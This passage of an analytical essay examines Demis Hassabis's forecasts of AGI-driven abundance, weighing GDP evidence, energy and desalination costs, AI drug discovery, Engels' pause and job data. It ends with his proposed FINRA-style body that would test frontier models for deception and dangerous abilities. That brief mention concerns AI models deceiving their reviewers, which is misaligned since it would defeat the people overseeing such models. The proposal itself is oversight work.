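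The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame". The ten years apply to AI's abilities, not to the economic change, so someone who expects the transformation to take 30 years could still sign the statement. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague".

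Acemoglu signed the statement without retracting his earlier view. He explained that he wanted to redirect AI towards helping workers, because he regards the pursuit of AGI as an agenda for displacing them. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, thinks that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam, but he was on leave at Anthropic when he said so. Another organiser, Tom Cunningham of METR, said "We are driving in the fog". The statement is good evidence that many leading economists now take a change on this scale seriously, but they committed themselves to almost nothing about how likely it is.

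### Where it shows up in GDP

The economists Hassabis complained about at Stanford, who ask where AI shows up in GDP, have some reason to ask. In July 2026 *The New York Times* ran the headline "U.S. Workers Are More Productive Than Ever. A.I. Isn't the Key", listed in a fasterplease roundup. Record productivity is normal in an economy that grows in most years, so the part about AI is more informative. The roundup also listed a *Wall Street Journal* headline about a boom in building data centres and not much else. Building data centres adds to GDP immediately, even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive, so a rise in GDP would not by itself show that Hassabis was right.

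GDP also leaves out some of what AI does, because it counts very little of the value of free products. For example, Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's protein structures, and Hassabis said the cost of finding them by experiment would have been "incalculable".

He has a stronger case when he says that present figures are the wrong place to look, because by his own account AGI does not exist yet. In 1800, some thirty years after Watt's patent, an economist with modern statistics would have found almost no effect from steam on growth. Steam's contribution to growth was trivial for about 60 years after the patent and strongest after 80 to 100. At ten times the speed, the contribution would be trivial for about six years and strongest after eight to ten. If AGI arrives in 2029 and follows the same course, its effect on growth should be obvious by about 2035, and this defence would no longer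 hold after that. Most of the gain would come at the end of Hassabis's decade or after it.

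## Radical abundance, and who would receive it

The last part of Hassabis's forecast is "radical abundance", which he also calls post-scarcity. He expects a world in which a lack of resources no longer limits what people can do. This would take more than growth, because an economy can grow extremely fast and still have shortages. He told WIRED in June 2025 that radical abundance should follow from AGI "if everything goes well", and Fortune (2025) included that condition when it quoted him.

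Hassabis's path to abundance starts with what he calls root-node problems, where solving one opens the way to solving many others. Protein structure is his model case. He told his Stanford audience that he chose it for its "downstream effects" on drug discovery and basic biology, according to McDowell's transcript. He hopes AI will do the same for energy and materials. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he bet on fusion and solar power as the main energy sources 20 to 40 years from now, and hoped AI would help find better batteries, solar materials and superconductors. Energy would then be "almost free or perhaps free", and things that take a lot of energy to make would become cheaper too.

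### What nearly free energy would change

Hassabis's favourite example is water. Desalination already works, he told Fridman, but it costs so much that only fairly wealthy countries such as Singapore and Israel use it. With cheap energy, every country with a coast could use it. The same energy could split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. He thought this, combined with rockets that land themselves, could amount to "a bus service to space" and make asteroid mining possible.

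Hassabis is right that cheap energy would make desalinated water cheaper, but the saving is smaller than it sounds. A modern plant uses about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours to desalinate a cubic metre of seawater, and electricity typically makes up a third to a half of the cost. Even with free power, the water would cost at least half as much as it does now, because people would still have to pay for the plant, replacement filters and pipes. Power probably wouldn't be free either. Sunlight is free, but people have to pay for solar panels and a grid, and a fusion reactor is much harder to build than a solar panel.

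The rocket example is weaker. Fuel accounts for less than 1% of the price of a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch, so free fuel would hardly change the price. Free fuel would matter more if rockets became as reusable as airliners, but then most of the saving would come from reusing the rockets.

His claim that people would start colonising the galaxy in 2030 is weaker still. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, asked readers to "think that through for a minute" and called even AGI within a year far-fetched. Distance is a better objection, since a craft travelling at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres a second, would take some 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. Hassabis does not seem to have answered Futurism, and the date may have referred to the whole era of human flourishing he had just described. Later, at Stanford, he allowed more time, expecting travel to the stars and the use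 of resources from across the solar system within "10, 20, 30 years". That timescale is conceivable for mining an asteroid but wildly optimistic for reaching a star.

His dates for the good times on Earth also vary. He told WIRED 2030. In February 2026 he predicted a golden era of discovery starting between 2036 and 2041, and in April he hoped to be entering one in five years or more. The headline of Lichtenberg's article places "a 10- or 15-year shakeout" before the renaissance, but "shakeout" is Fortune's word. The remarks it quotes from Hassabis give the length of the wait without calling it turmoil. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who loses a job in 2030, because ten years of disruption before abundance would be much worse than abundance within ten years.

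### What would stay scarce

Hassabis told Fridman that abundance would ease the scarcity of resources "including land", and mentioned tigers and villagers who need the same forest. Cheap energy could help there by letting farmers grow more food on less land, leaving more for the tigers. It would do little for people who all want to live in central London. *No Price Like Home* (2017), by Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger, attributes about 80% of the rise in house prices in 14 rich countries since the Second World War to the price of land. Incomes grew enormously over those decades, and people spent part of the gain bidding against each other for the same places.

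Some goods would stay scarce even with radical abundance, because much of their value depends on other people not having them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Examples include a place at a famous university and being richer than the neighbours. Human attention would stay limited too. Hassabis told WIRED that people wouldn't want a robot nurse. If he is right, the number of good nurses will still limit the supply of good nursing.

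Hassabis partly concedes the point. He told Fridman that "human foibles" would survive abundance, and that people who wanted more than a basic provision would have to acquire "incredibly rare skills". People would therefore still compete, and those with rare skills, land or shares would have the advantage. On this account, radical abundance amounts to cheap necessities: water, power, food and perhaps medicine. Most people alive would benefit greatly, but they would still need prices and would still argue about who gets what.

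### Drug discovery as a test

Hassabis has done most to make the mechanism work in medicine. AlphaFold passed the first step easily. In fifty years of laboratory work, scientists had found about 150,000 protein structures, some of which took years. AlphaFold predicts one in seconds. Hassabis said at Stanford that researchers on neglected tropical diseases could now skip the work of finding structures and start on the drugs. He also thought AlphaFold made a bigger difference for plants and animals than for humans, because laboratories had concentrated on human proteins.

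But a structure is "only one small part of that whole process", he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He says that a drug takes ten years on average to get from a target in the body to the market, and that only about one in ten succeeds. His company Isomorphic Labs is building models for the rest of the design work, such as predicting where a molecule will bind and whether it is toxic. In February 2026 the company reported that its design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how molecules fit proteins. Hassabis hopes to cut discovery from years to months, and perhaps one day to weeks.

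As of early December 2026, Isomorphic has not announced a human trial. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. A year later he told Fortune that, if preclinical work succeeded, the company would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of 2026. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, but Hassabis still spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reported that no candidate had entered one. The same article estimated the company's value at $50 billion, but that figure reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that the drugs work.

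Another company, Insilico Medicine, has got much further with rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The project began around 2019 and had a candidate about 18 months later, much faster than usual. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a 71-patient trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, so the benefit could easily shrink in a larger trial.

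Insilico Medicine (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, announced that that larger trial, Phase 3, began on 9 September. It is the last big test before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well. Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the project began, which is no faster than Hassabis's average for an ordinary drug. AI shortened the design, but doctors still have to wait to see how patients respond.

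AI could also make drugs less likely to fail. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate, though few of the drugs had got that far. If later drugs do better, patients could get many more medicines, even if each one takes just as long to reach them.

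Hassabis acknowledged the delay when the host of 20VC, whose mother has multiple sclerosis, asked about it. He said that the full design engine would take another five to ten years and that trials would still take many years after that. In Versolexis's transcript, he then says that once a few dozen AI-designed drugs have been through the whole process, regulators can check the models' predictions against the results, and "maybe 10 further years" on they might trust the models enough to skip steps such as animal testing. On those figures, the shortcuts would arrive between about 2041 and 2046. If AGI comes in 2029 and the forecast's decade starts then, much of the medical revolution would fall outside that decade.

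### Engels' pause

In early industrial Britain, most workers waited decades for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Allen argues that new machines made capital more valuable, so profits took a growing share of national income, and that wages rose once owners had reinvested enough of those profits to increase demand for labour. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

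Other historians dispute this. Gregory Clark's figures for building workers show pay rising considerably faster in the early nineteenth century. Crafts argued in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) that labour's share of national income changed little. He attributed slow wage growth to slow productivity growth and to a rise in the prices of what workers bought relative to the prices of what they made. He concluded that the Industrial Revolution is not a good example of machines badly reducing labour's share, but he agreed with Allen that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than their output.

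At ten times the speed, a sixty-year pause in wage growth would last six years, but wages might not recover as they did then. In Allen's account, they recovered because growing industries needed more workers. AGI in Hassabis's sense could do whatever mental work a new business needed, so new investment might go mostly into more machines. Wages would then catch up only if there were still enough tasks that people did better, or that customers preferred people to do.

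Hassabis wants to reduce the harm this time, but he does not wish the Industrial Revolution had never happened. On 20VC he pointed out that child mortality had been 40% before it and that modern medicine came out of it. That is reasonable, though the people it harmed mostly missed the medical benefits. In England, about 150 of every 1,000 babies still died before their first birthday in 1900, long after the handloom weavers had lost their trade.

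James Hughes, a sociologist who writes about emerging technology, responded to the WIRED interview by arguing that abundance would be a struggle over distribution. The interviewer, Steven Levy, had already objected along similar lines that rich countries have enormous abundance and do not share it fairly. Hassabis agreed that people had been bad at cooperating, but hoped that abundance would make them less selfish, because with cheap desalination, for instance, nobody would have to lose water for somebody else to have it. This reasoning works well for two countries that share a river but poorly for profits, which shareholders can keep even when water is plentiful.

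Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, also warned of serious social unrest when he shared a stage with Hassabis in Athens in September 2025. He said it could follow if people saw vast wealth going to a few companies and no benefit to themselves. Hassabis does not dispute this, and says the gains must be broadly shared.

### Jobs so far

Lauren Weinstein, a technology commentator, complained that the WIRED interview played down lost jobs. In the interview, Hassabis pointed to the usual pattern of better jobs replacing old ones and said that AI tools would make people "a little bit superhuman". Hassabis's later warnings partly address the complaint.

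The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). Some employers are probably hiring fewer beginners because of AI, which is far from mass unemployment, but these figures concern systems that Hassabis does not count as AGI.

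### His remedies

Hassabis has suggested many ways to share the gains, most of them in a sentence or two. In July 2025 he told Fridman that economists and philosophers should think about "universal basic provision or something like that", perhaps as services that everyone would receive. By December he was calling universal basic income only a possible part of the solution. In Versolexis's transcript of the Google DeepMind podcast, he describes an idea from economist friends: people would get credits to vote on local spending, such as a playground or an extra classroom, and those whose choices turned out well might get more influence in the next vote. He did not say who would judge the results, or how to stop the winners from accumulating power. He also did not estimate the cost of any of these ideas or propose a tax to pay for them.

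On 20VC he made the more practical suggestion that pension funds might buy into all the big AI companies, or that every country might have a sovereign wealth fund that did so. Governments already know how to make such investments. Isomorphic's investors include Singapore's state-owned Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the UK Sovereign AI Fund. But these are rich places. Poor countries have much less to invest, and the largest pensions go to people who had well-paid jobs.

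Hassabis told Fridman that society had to create the abundance first and work out how to distribute it second. Distributing it through shares requires the reverse order, because a fund that waits for the abundance will pay a price that already includes it.

At Stanford, Hassabis went further, saying that a post-scarcity world must need a new economic system, probably one that people haven't tried. Two months later, in his July 2026 essay, he only asked what new economic models would help everyone thrive.

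The essay's detailed proposal is about safety. Hassabis wants the United States to create a standards body for the most capable models, similar to FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would look for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary".

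The essay does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or how anyone would enforce it. The body would not distribute any money, and its main benefit to workers would be time. Spreading the change over twenty years instead of ten might help them more than any of his economic ideas, and would also make his forecast of the speed wrong.

The philosopher John Gray doubts that anyone can slow AI down. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, his April 2026 New Statesman review of Mallaby's biography, he argued that global bans are unenforceable because China and other countries would keep developing AI. Hassabis's proposal partly allows for this, since the tests could apply to models from any country. The testing body would have some influence over a Chinese company that wants American customers, but none over one that sells only in China.

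Gray also warned that AI could bring "a new age of mass poverty" instead of abundance. He compared today's lawyers and accountants to farm labourers whom tractors displaced in the Industrial Revolution. Tractors came about a century later, so threshing machines would have been a better example, but the comparison still works. It is a reason to worry about the transition, but it does not show that poverty would last, since a society with far more output could afford to prevent it if enough voters wanted to.

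His objection to the idea of solving society's problems is harder to answer. He argued that what counts as a problem is a value judgement, since one person sees family breakdown in a rising divorce rate and another sees women's freedom. Hassabis largely agrees. He writes in his essay that technologists alone should not settle questions of values, and he has called for great new philosophers to help. How to distribute income is one of those questions, because people disagree about whether it should depend on work, need or ownership, and they would probably still disagree if there were eleven times as much of it.
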